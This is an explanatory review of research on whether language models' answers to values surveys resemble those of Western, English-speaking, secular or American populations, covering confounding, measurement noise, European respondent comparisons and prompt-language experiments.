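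Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, scored countries on the five WEIRD traits, as Qi and colleagues did, with no separate score for English. They coded "Western" as 1 or 0, following the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose definition combines language, religion and shared history. Of the five models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, BLOOM and Qwen), GPT-3.5 agreed most with WEIRD countries, especially on the "Western" and "Democratic" measures, but we can't tell from these scores whether its answers were closer to Britain's than to Germany's.

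### What adding Britain, Canada and Australia would fix

Suppose a researcher adds Britain, Canada and Australia to the sample, and each scores 0.80, an invented figure. All three are English-speaking, educated and secular by these rough codes, but none is American. The columns for English-speaking and American are therefore no longer identical, and the regression can estimate a separate effect for each. Speaking English adds 0.15, the difference between the three new countries' score and the average for Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia. Being American adds another 0.04.

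But without Russia, the effect of English falls to 0.03. The three new countries are then compared only with rich countries, and they score only slightly higher. So the size of the "English" effect depends on which non-English-speaking countries are in the sample.

Only the United States has a 1 in the "American" column, so the regression will always fit it perfectly. The "American" coefficient therefore picks up anything unusual about the country, along with any measurement error, and adding more countries won't help. It would help more to look at questions on which Americans disagree with Britons and Canadians.

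Besides speaking English, the new countries are rich democracies with institutions that originated in Britain, so a column marked "English-speaking" could just as well be marked "British heritage".

An index from IFFS, a Swedish research institute, shows how hard it is to tell these populations apart. It uses the seventh wave of the WVS to score countries from 0 to 100 on personal freedom, tolerance and equality. Britain scores 69, and Canada, Australia and Germany each score 68. The Netherlands scores 71 and Sweden 76. As with the question on abortion, a model that resembled Britons would resemble Germans about as closely. The United States scores only 62, the same as Uruguay and close to Japan at 60. Big Think also describes it as an atypical member of the English-speaking group on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

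### Countries that would separate the factors

Some countries and regions have unusual combinations of traits, which makes them more informative than another rich Western democracy.

| Country or region | Combination of traits | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | English-speaking and European, with a Catholic heritage | Britain and the Netherlands |
| Quebec | French-speaking and less churchgoing, within Canada | The rest of Canada |
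| Singapore | English widely used, rich, not Western | Japan and Hong Kong |
| Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines | English widely used, very religious, not rich or Western | Neighbours where fewer people use English |
| Czechia | Very secular, European, not English-speaking | Poland and Slovakia |
| Japan | Secular, rich and educated, neither Western nor English-speaking | The United States and Germany |
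| Chile | Fairly rich and democratic, Spanish-speaking | The United States and Argentina |

Quebec may offer the cleanest comparison, because its people share a national government and much of an economy with other Canadians. The rest of Canada should match the models better than Quebec does if English matters most, while Quebec should match them better if secularism matters most. Wedgwood and colleagues compared their 2026 models with Canadians who took the survey in French, but they didn't include English-speaking Canadians.

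Ireland would show whether agreement extends to an English-speaking country that has contributed relatively little of the world's English text. Most of the ranking studies use the seventh wave of the WVS, which did not include Ireland, though the ESS does cover it.

Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines test a different version of the language explanation. They score 32, 41 and 44 on the IFFS index, so sharing English with Britain hasn't given them British values. If models matched all three unusually well, that would suggest that English matters wherever people use it. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because a model that acquired its values through English would still match Nigerians badly if most of its training text came from American and British writers.

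Japan, Chile and Singapore help to separate wealth from being Western. Zhou and colleagues note that Japan and Chile meet the criteria for WEIRD countries without counting as Western. But wealth also tends to come with internet access. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025) tested how well GPT, Claude, Gemma and Llama models predicted people's life satisfaction in 64 countries. The errors were smaller in richer countries with more internet access and larger in more unequal ones. Life satisfaction isn't a value, but the same could happen with values. A rich country may match a model well simply because more of its people write online.

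### Why 60 countries are not 60 independent tests

Adding more countries to the sample helps less than one might expect, because countries copy and inherit from one another. Australia, Canada and New Zealand got much of their law, language and religion from Britain. If a model's answers closely match those of people in all four countries, the matches may result from this shared history and so may not be four independent pieces of evidence.

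A standard formula shows how much information is lost when observations resemble one another:

effective number of countries = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of countries and r is the correlation between their scores after accounting for the traits in the regression. With five English-speaking countries and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 5 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.2, so the five countries would provide little more information than one.

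*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) used simulated data for 236 nations to measure how often resemblance between nations produces false findings. The two variables in the simulations had no causal connection, but nations resembled each other because they were neighbours or shared cultural ancestry. Ordinary regressions should find a false relationship about 5% of the time. They did so up to 77% of the time when neighbouring nations strongly resembled each other. For resemblance due to shared cultural ancestry, the figure was 36%.

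The two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map are affected too. Claessens and colleagues estimated cultural ancestry from how closely nations' languages are related. This ancestry accounted for roughly half of the variation between nations in traditional versus secular values, and roughly 80% in survival versus self-expression values. They also reviewed 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8% tried to correct for such connections. When they reanalysed 12 published correlations with better controls, six were compatible with no relationship.

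Their preferred remedy is a regression that accounts for the similar results expected from nations with related languages. In their simulations, this removed the false positives from shared ancestry. But it also adjusts away similarity between Britain and Australia that is expected from their shared language, which is what a test of the language explanation needs to measure. Because German, Dutch and Swedish are related to English, the correction removes part of the difference between "English-speaking" and "northern European" too. Comparing regions within one country, such as Quebec and Ontario, avoids much of this problem.

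### Why national averages can mislead about graduates

Even a perfect sample of countries couldn't settle the question about education, because a pattern between countries can run in the opposite direction from the pattern within them. Here is an invented example:

| | Share of graduates | Agreement with graduates | Agreement with others | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 20% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
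| Country Y | 60% | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Within each country, graduates agree with the model less than everyone else does. But Country Y, which has more graduates, agrees with the model more overall, so a country ranking would make education appear to increase agreement. Something else about Country Y, perhaps its wealth or its language, raises agreement among both graduates and non-graduates.

Likewise, a secular country could match a model well because of views that its religious and non-religious citizens share. Researchers also disagree about how informative national averages are. According to Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, some argue that values vary far more within nations than between them, while others defend the nation as a powerful cultural unit. Testing the education and secularism explanations properly requires individual respondents'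 answers.

### How noisy are the models' positions?

So far the example has treated the agreement scores as exact. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) measured how much 12 models' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map vary between repeated runs and prompt wordings. Most were small models from 2023 and 2024, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, but the study also included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

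They asked each question ten times with the same prompt, then in 30 different versions, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They then calculated a ratio for every pair of model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

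A ratio above 1 means that one model's answers vary more than the average answers of different models do. The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs for which the researchers could calculate it. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was above 1 on only one, but its ratios are minimums because the researchers recorded no variation between its repeated runs. Its answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable still differed from its first answer in 25 of 29 other wordings.

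The questions on national pride and abortion were among the least reliable, with ratios above 1 for 64% and 55% of the models that answered. Unfortunately, both are among the subjects that help to tell Americans from other Westerners. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality.

The "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries. If all 12 models gave nearly Swedish answers, the signal would be small and the ratio high, even though every model was clearly closer to Sweden than to Egypt. The 42% figure therefore shows that it is hard to tell models apart. The shifts on the map are more useful for telling countries apart.

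Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B, the most extreme case, by as much as 2.41 units on the map. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. Averaged over the models, a combative tone moved the answers 0.51 units in the secular direction.

Distances published by Tao and colleagues, whose map Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt, give a sense of scale. These are the countries closest to four OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier:

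| Model | Closest countries, with distance in map units |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58), Denmark (0.74) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97), New Zealand (0.98) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28), Iceland (0.31) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) |

GPT-4 Turbo is 0.21 from the Netherlands and 0.28 from Switzerland, so those two countries are at most 0.49 apart. The average effect of a combative tone is about that large. GPT-4o is 0.20 from Finland and about 1.57 from Uruguay, so those two are at most about 1.77 apart. Mistral-7B's largest shift was bigger than the distance between Finland and Uruguay.

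The United States and Germany are in neighbouring regions of the map, so the distance between them is probably between these two benchmarks. If so, a change of tone could move the most sensitive models from one country to the other, while the steadiest would hardly move. The closest country in the table also changes from one OpenAI model to the next, from Sweden to Australia to the Netherlands to Finland. The United States isn't among the closest countries listed for any of them.

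The countries' own positions are also uncertain. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) placed countries on the same map, but nine of them lacked data for at least one of the components, which made their positions less precise.

### Answer formats and unrepresentative questions

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar instability in larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They put 180 survey questions to the models, reversing the order of the options and asking for either an option's number or its full text. These changes shouldn't matter, but they often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation of people's answers across countries.

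Forcing a model to choose can even create a preference that disappears when the model can answer "no preference". An earlier study found that GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people from some countries more than others. Khan and colleagues got a similar result when they made the model choose between two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

They also tested whether agreement on a few subjects predicts agreement on others. They grouped 65 countries using all six of Hofstede's dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the results were close to chance for both the human data and the models' role-played answers. So if a model's answers on sexual morality resemble those of Dutch people, we can't assume that its answers on trust or the economy will too.

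Other evidence is more favourable to the surveys. A 2024 study by Moore and colleagues, reviewed in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found that larger models were fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, though less so on controversial topics. Khan and colleagues do not call the surveys useless either, and recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to overturn their own results.

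### Do the questions mean the same in every country?

Comparing two countries also assumes that people in both understand the questions and answer scales the same way. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. It requires that the same questions measure the same attitude in every country, and that an equal difference in attitude changes the answers by the same amount. Wightman and colleagues report that Alemán and Woods (2016) concluded that the WVS's value scales don't meet these requirements outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

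This matters less when comparing the United States with Germany, Australia or Japan. But it makes Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines less useful for separating language from the other factors. A model's poor agreement with Nigerians could partly reflect differences in how people use the scale.

Translation can distort comparisons even between Western countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the English survey asks whether "having casual sex" is justifiable, the Arabic version asks about sex outside marriage, and the German version describes intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Germans may well disapprove more of the German wording than of the English one. A model that answers the English question could then seem further from Germans than it is.

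### Why the broad tilt survives

The Western skew remains despite this noise, because the gap between the best and worst matches is much larger than the gaps among the best ones. GPT-4o is 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. It would have to move at least 1.95 units to be equally close to both, but a move of 0.005 units could put Andorra ahead of Finland. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, the friendly and combative tones also tended to push the models further towards secular and self-expression values, and so away from countries like Jordan.

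Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their 12 models on the map. With a neutral tone, all ten, including four from Chinese developers, landed in its self-expression half. Both they and Tao and colleagues used many wordings, which reduces random error but can't remove an error that affects every wording in the same direction, and both studies used the same ten questions in English. Nguyen and Ahmad think the skew may come as much from that way of asking as from the models' training data.

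The models' scores differed much more on the other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. GPT-4o mini scored −1.72, on the traditional side; GPT-4o scored 0.18, near the middle; and Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.96, far on the secular side. Tao and colleagues also found that OpenAI's models were consistent on self-expression but varied on secularism. The models vary most on the axis that would best show whether they resemble Americans or Germans and Swedes, since religion is one of the main things that separates these publics.

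## Religion and education: results by question and by respondent

The secular axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map combines answers on subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride, so a model can get a middling score by answering like a Swede on one question and like an American on another. National averages also hide differences between believers and atheists, and between graduates and people who left school early.

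Models resemble secular Europeans most clearly on questions about sexual morality, while results on religion itself are more mixed. Among individual Europeans, models agree most with educated, well-off and less religious people, but country of residence predicts agreement at least as well as 15 such traits combined.

### Sexual morality

For each survey question, *LLMs and Cultural Values* reports how much the answers vary between countries, both for people and for the ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

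coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the countries' average answers ÷ mean of those averages

A value of 0 means every country gives the same average answer. In the table, the default answers come from prompts in 11 languages with no country named. The role-played answers come from English prompts that each name one of 11 countries.

| Question | People | Models, default answers | Models, role-played answers |
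|---|---|---|---|
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Is suicide justifiable? | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Is sex before marriage justifiable? | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| How important is religion in your life? | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Is divorce justifiable? | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Countries disagree about homosexuality more than about any other WVS question in the study. The survey didn't ask Egyptians this question, and the disagreement would probably be even greater with all 11 countries included. Yet the models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same rating in at least ten of the 11 languages.

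Part of the gap arises because the coefficient divides by the average rating, so answers near the top of the scale produce a lower figure for the same spread. But even if the models' average rating were twice as high as people's, this would only lower 0.59 to about 0.30, still three times the models' figure. On suicide, though, the models' default answers varied almost as much as people's.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, also found that one model's moral judgments changed with the language of the prompt but didn't reproduce the moral differences between countries.

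A model that approves of homosexuality in every language is a poor match for the average American. In the Pew figures, Americans are far more likely than other Western publics to call it morally wrong. Answers to this question are therefore evidence against a specifically American skew, but they are much less useful for telling whether the models are closer to Britain or to Germany.

### Religion and national pride

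Naming a country changes the models' answers about religion much more than their answers about homosexuality. When the models were told to play a person from a given country, their answers on the importance of religion varied slightly more between countries than people's did (0.41 against 0.37), mostly in the right direction. This was one of the three WVS questions on which the models best reproduced the differences between countries. Their role-played answers on homosexuality understated the differences between countries by about half.

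The default answers on religion are harder to characterize. The literature review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a 2024 study that introduced a tool called CAVA and tried it on the WVS religion questions with seven widely used models. The models consistently rated religion as highly important, except when told to answer from certain European perspectives. On religion, then, some models of the time answered more like Americans than Swedes, even though models of the same period gave very permissive answers about sexual morality.

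Newer models appear to be more secular. In June 2026, The Economist gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), the models were often more secular than the average respondent in every country surveyed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash surpassed Sweden, apparently on tolerance and environmental concern.

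The two results aren't directly comparable. CAVA used questions about religion, while the secular end of The Economist's map also reflects support for abortion and euthanasia. A model could rate religion as important and still score as fairly secular if its answers supported both.

Talkie, a model trained on text published before 1931, was the only one outside the tolerant half of The Economist's map. It gave more conservative and less secular answers than the other models. Il Post reports that it was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, whose values none of the models reflected.

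Models often don't give a usable answer about national pride. Of the 63 questions in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, "How proud are you to be a citizen of your country?" had the lowest share of valid replies, followed by the question on abortion. The pride question comes from Hofstede's questionnaire. Only countries' scores on its broad dimensions are public, so Bulté and Rigouts Terryn couldn't compare the valid replies with those of Americans or Germans.

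### Religion in everyday advice

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention religion when asked about subjects such as grief, marriage and guilt, which people bring to chatbots more often than surveys. The study put 150 questions, none explicitly about religion, to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Examples include "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

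Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models tested, also judged all the answers. Any mention of a religion, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation earned full marks, but only about 8% of the answers included one. The rate was close to 10% for most models, but xAI's Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more often.

Wingate and colleagues also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect an answer to each question to mention religion. The typical rating was around 3 ("maybe") on a scale from 1 to 5. Even non-religious people gave moderate ratings. Across the original pool of 343 questions, people's expectations and the models' mentions of religion were only weakly correlated, at 0.26.

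This gap probably overstates how far the models depart from what Americans want, for several reasons:

- The researchers chose the 150 questions because they showed the largest mismatch between people and models in the pool of 343.
- They asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", and someone might expect a friend to mention prayer without expecting it from a chatbot.
- Some of the scoring looks harsh. GPT-5.4 told a user who regretted past mistakes that it might help to see a "spiritual advisor", among others, but the researchers present this as an answer without religious content.

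The researchers work at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, four American universities with religious affiliations. They don't interpret the result as hostility to religion, and the answers they quote are practical and polite. Advice can leave out religion because the writer doesn't know what the reader believes. The study had no European participants. Swedes might expect far fewer mentions of religion, and the same answers would then suit them better.

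### How a secular model can still match Americans

If models are this permissive and secular, it seems odd that the United States comes first or nearly first in so many country rankings. Part of the explanation is the type of score. As noted earlier, the correlation used in *LLMs and Cultural Values* can be high even when the model is more permissive than the population. Here are some invented ratings, where 10 means "always justifiable":

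| Behaviour | Model | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 9 | 6 |
| Divorce | 8 | 7 |
| Abortion | 7 | 5 |
| Suicide | 3 | 3 |
| Parents beating children | 1 | 2 |

The correlation between these two columns is 0.95, although the model is three points more permissive on homosexuality and two points more permissive on abortion. A country's answers can therefore correlate strongly with the model's while differing on the subjects that people argue about most. A score based on distance would include these gaps, but it would average them with the gaps on dozens of other questions, where Americans may be closer to the model.

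The model may also match some Americans closely and others badly. As the Pew figures by party showed, a model that had learned only the views of American Democrats would answer much like British or Canadian respondents on abortion and homosexuality. Testing for this requires comparing models with particular groups of Americans.

### Early evidence from the United States

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues made that comparison in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). According to the review in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, they asked nine models 1,489 questions from Pew's American surveys. None of the models matched the American public well by default. Recent models post-trained with human feedback, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003, matched it worst.

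The models represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers least well. According to Wingate and colleagues' summary of the study, the models' answers were closest to the opinions of younger, college-educated, liberal Americans. Describing a group in the prompt brought the answers only slightly closer to that group's, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

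The review describes two other studies with broadly similar results. Benkler and colleagues (2023) gave text-davinci-003 six WVS questions along with an age, sex and nationality to imitate, and found that its answers leaned towards the moral views of younger people. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared four models' answers with those of Egyptians and Americans. Agreement varied less across social classes and levels of education when they prompted the models with detailed personal profiles.

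All of these models are now out of date. Santurkar and colleagues found that the early models did not represent the average American. But because the study covered only Americans, it can't show whether the models matched a liberal graduate in Boston better than one in Berlin.

### Comparing models with 50,116 Europeans

Wightman and colleagues published the most informative study of individual respondents in August 2026. They used the European Social Survey's eleventh round, from 2023 and 2024, which covered 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They avoided the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen its questions and published results during training.

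They tested ten models: GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5; Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7; DeepSeek V3 and V4; Mistral Large; and Mistral Medium 3.5 at two levels of reasoning effort, counted as two models. Every prompt was in English and named no country, so these are the models' default answers.

The survey questions covered subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and gay rights. For 21 of them, respondents read a short description of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rated how similar they were to that person. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. They dropped eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions, that at least one model never answered. Dropping them may have hidden some of the disagreement between models and conservative respondents.

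For each respondent and question, the agreement score is:

agreement = 1 − (difference between the person's and the model's answers ÷ number of options)

If a model strongly agrees that gay couples should have equal adoption rights (option 1 of 5) and a respondent disagrees (option 4), their answers are three steps apart, so the score is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The researchers average these scores over all questions to get one score per person for each model. They calculate how far a group's average is above or below the average for all respondents, and average that difference over the ten models.

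The models' overall scores ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. These scores depended on which questions the researchers included and which answer they counted as a model's most common. The differences between groups of people were much more stable, so the researchers focused on those.

### Which Europeans agree most with the models

Agreement with the models rose with education and jumped noticeably between people with master's degrees and those with doctorates. It also rose with income and was higher among white-collar workers. Unemployed people tended to agree less, and people interested in politics tended to agree more.

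Religious people agreed less with the models than non-religious people did. Among religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians had the lowest scores and Protestants the highest, with Catholics in between. The table shows some of these gaps. Its last column converts each gap into steps on a six-option question, the format of the 21 descriptions.

| Comparison | Gap in agreement score | Steps per six-option question |
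|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest and lowest countries | 0.090 | 0.54 |
| Protestants and the lowest religious groups | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.06 |

These differences are small for any one person. On a six-option question, Bulgarians would on average be about 0.54 steps further from the models than Swedes. The country gap was still larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social trait.

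Wightman and colleagues suggest that conservative views on gender equality and gay rights may explain the lower scores of religious people. The models either refused questions on these subjects or answered in favour of equal rights. This would fit the WVS results on homosexuality.

The high score for Protestants is hard to explain by secularism alone, since they identify with a religion. Geography may be part of the reason. Many of Europe's Protestants live in Scandinavia and Germany, where plenty of church members are not very devout, while most Orthodox Christians live in eastern and south-eastern Europe. Identifying as Protestant may therefore reflect where someone lives as much as what they believe.

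Some findings suggest that the models don't mainly reflect the views of young, urban internet users. Agreement with the models was higher among people living on farms or in the countryside than among people in big cities. It was highest among those who spent the most time online and those who spent the least. The heaviest users may have written more of the models' training text, but that can't explain the high agreement among people who are hardly online. Whether young or old people agreed more depended on the model, whereas in the early American studies the models' answers were closer to those of young people.

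### Sweden ahead of Britain and Ireland

The survey can test the language explanation within Europe because it includes 1,684 respondents from the United Kingdom and 2,017 from Ireland. If that explanation is right, respondents in both countries should agree with the models more than those in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden do, especially when the prompts are in English. But Sweden had the highest agreement. Wightman and colleagues report that Scandinavian and central European countries matched the models best, and some Balkan and Baltic countries matched them worst.

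This is hard to reconcile with speaking English being what matters most, but language could still have a smaller effect. Sweden is more secular than Britain, so Britain could still score higher than equally secular countries where English isn't the main language. Ireland's Catholic heritage could lower its score regardless of language, since Catholics agree with the models less than Protestants do.

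Sweden's first place fits the secularism explanation better, though Sweden is also rich, highly educated and historically Protestant. The sample did not include Czechia, which is very secular but has a different history and would have helped to separate these traits.

### Do graduates and non-believers explain the country gaps?

Models could agree more with Sweden than with Bulgaria simply because Sweden has more graduates, more comfortable households and fewer religious people. Suppose that in two countries the models' agreement is 0.65 with graduates and 0.60 with everyone else. If graduates make up 60% of the first country and 20% of the second, the national averages are 0.63 and 0.61. Recalculating the averages as if each country had 40% graduates gives 0.62 for both.

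If both groups score 0.05 lower in the second country, the original averages are 0.63 and 0.56, and the adjusted averages are 0.62 and 0.57. Most of the gap remains because a Swede and a Bulgarian with the same education would still score differently.

Wightman and colleagues made this adjustment for all 15 traits together, using a method called inverse propensity weighting. They first estimated the probability that someone with a given set of traits would live in a particular country. They then gave each respondent a weight:

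weight = survey weight ÷ estimated probability of living in one's own country

With equal survey weights, a Bulgarian with traits typical of Bulgaria and a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, while one with traits rare there and a probability of 0.02 gets a weight of 50. This weighting makes each country's sample more like the European sample as a whole.

The country gaps hardly changed. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The largest proportional drop was about 15%, for Mistral Large. For six of the ten models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. So having more graduates or more comfortable households doesn't fully explain why Sweden matches the models better than Bulgaria does.

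The adjustment is less convincing for religion. After reweighting, countries still differed noticeably in their mix of religious denominations. The method relies on finding people with similar traits in every country, but there are few Protestants in Bulgaria or Orthodox Christians in Sweden. Religion could therefore explain more of the country gap than these results suggest.

### How much the country and the person each explain

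The researchers also tried to predict each person's agreement score. They tested their predictions on respondents they had held back from the fitting, and measured how much of the variation between people they could explain. Explaining 100% would mean getting everyone's score exactly right, and explaining 0% would mean doing no better than guessing the average for everyone.

| Information used | Lowest result | Highest result |
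|---|---|---|
| Country only | 7.3% (Mistral Large) | 27.8% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Country and all 15 traits | 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) | 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

For the other eight models, country alone explained between 15% and 22%. For every model, country explained at least about as much as the 15 social traits combined. Country and traits together explained much more than either alone. For Claude Opus 4.7, adding the traits to country raised the share explained by more than 20 percentage points, so social differences within countries matter too.

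The effects of the traits mostly added together. Including interactions between traits, or letting a trait's effect vary by country, improved the prediction only moderately. This suggests that education, income and religion are related to agreement in broadly similar ways across Europe.

Even the best prediction explained less than half of the variation in how closely people agree with a model. Two people with the same country, education, income and religion can still differ a great deal.

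### Nations or social groups?

The debate over whether values vary more within nations or between them predates language models. As Wightman and colleagues recount, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) held that values vary more within nations, and Greenfield (2014) explained this variation as people adapting their values to local social conditions. Akaliyski and colleagues (2021) argued instead that nations influence values more than demographic groups or shared world religions do.

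Researchers also disagree about whether demographic traits relate to personal values in the same way everywhere. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the relationship varies considerably by country, but Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture makes little or no difference to how age and gender relate to values.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a value. Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the 21 descriptions of people, which cover abstract priorities such as success, safety, tradition and helping others. For the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, country explained much less of the variation than it had with all the questions, and much less than social traits did. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, because country still explained much more of its variation than social traits did.

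The full set of questions also covers trust in institutions, European unification and climate policy. Answers to these depend partly on a country's politics and news media. A Swede and a Bulgarian may both care about nature but disagree about whether governments will act on climate change. Counting such expectations about governments as values makes nations look more important relative to social groups.

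For anyone trying to correct the skew, hiring raters from more countries would address the differences in political attitudes, but recruiting people with less education or lower incomes might do more to represent basic priorities.

### Moderate answers and missing Americans

Some models tend to choose the middle of the scale, which raises their scores without bringing their views closer to people's. On a question with 11 options from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 is at most five steps from any respondent, so its score can't fall below 0.55, while a model that answers 10 can score as low as 0.09.

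Mistral Large and one of the Claude Opus models often chose the middle, although the researchers name the Opus version as 4.7 in one place and 4.6 in another. Mistral Large and both of these Opus versions also had the highest overall scores, apart from a near tie with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This does not mean that their values are the most European.

A tendency towards middle answers also favours groups who avoid extreme ones. To check whether this explained the results, Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. Some groups scored higher than others with it, but the overall pattern differed from that of the real models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* also describes its ten older models as fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Strong leanings on a few topics may therefore account for much of the difference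 between groups.

The European study used only one wording of each question, and English prompts may have produced different answers than Swedish or Bulgarian ones. Its main limitation for testing the American explanation is that it included no Americans. Secular graduates in Stockholm agree with current models more than religious people without degrees in Sofia do, but secular graduates in Boston might agree even more.

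## Experiments that change the language of the prompt

Wightman and colleagues asked all their questions in English, as did many of the studies that rank countries. English prompts might cause part of the skew by leading a model to answer as an English speaker would. If that were the whole explanation, asking in Dutch should bring the answers closer to those of Dutch people, and asking in Spanish closer to those of people in Spain or Chile.

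Changing the language of the prompt changes the answers, but studies disagree about whether it moves them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. One prominent result on whether models favour American values when prompted in Dutch or Portuguese reversed between the first version of the paper and the published one.

### What a change of language can show

Changing the language of the prompt can show whether English prompts cause the skew, but it can't rule out English training text, because a model can learn values from English text and express them in any language it can write. The literature review in *LLMs and Cultural Values* cites a 2023 finding that English seems to work as GPT-3.5's "native language". It also describes a study by Kharchenko and colleagues, who asked five models for advice in 35 languages. They suggested that models may have learned about other cultures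 mainly from English text, and so from an outsider's point of view. Such a model could write fluent Dutch even if it had learned about Dutch culture mostly from English speakers' descriptions.

Post-training can have the same effect. Google's Gemma models, for example, learned to follow instructions mainly from English examples, according to Rystrøm and colleagues.

A model's answers can also change with the language of the prompt without getting closer to those of people who speak that language. In an early test covered by the same review, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2023) put survey questions to three older multilingual models in 13 languages. The answers differed between languages, but not in the way that people's answers differ between countries. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions for Claude into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and Liu and colleagues report that this didn't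 bring the answers closer to those of people who speak these languages.

According to PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, Lu Doris Zhang and Jackson Lu found that the same model shows different cultural tendencies in different languages. *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) argues that this line of work used too few test items and models to support general conclusions.

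### American values against local values

Rystrøm and colleagues tested this more directly. They asked models about the same topics in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and checked whether the answers agreed more with Americans or with people in the countries where each language is native.

Rystrøm and colleagues asked each model to imagine interviews with ten people from an unnamed country. In the first version of the study, they combined 35 topics with five wordings of each topic and ten wordings of the instructions, which gave 1,750 prompts. They drew 300 of these for each language, translated them with GPT-3.5 Turbo and checked the translations by hand. After they discarded replies in the wrong format or language, between 111 and 299 remained for each combination of model and language. The smallest set had about three replies per topic.

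A second model then sorted the interviews, and the share in favour leaves out people who were neither for nor against. If seven people were for, one was against and two were neither, the share is 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. The main quantity is the difference between two of the study's rank correlations:

US bias = agreement with Americans − agreement with the local population

The researchers estimated this with a regression that gives a figure for each model in each language, using random answers as the baseline. A positive figure means the model agrees more with Americans than with local people.

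The first version, from February 2025, covered six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and three sizes of Gemma 2. The published version, from September 2025, added three OLMo 2 models from AI2, an American research institute. The table shows how many models had a US bias in each language.

| Prompt language | First version, six models | Published version, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 9 |
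| Dutch | 5 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 0 | 9 |

The results for Dutch and Portuguese are nearly opposite. The three extra models can't explain the difference, because in Dutch the bias disappeared from all the original models that had shown it, while in Portuguese it appeared in all six.

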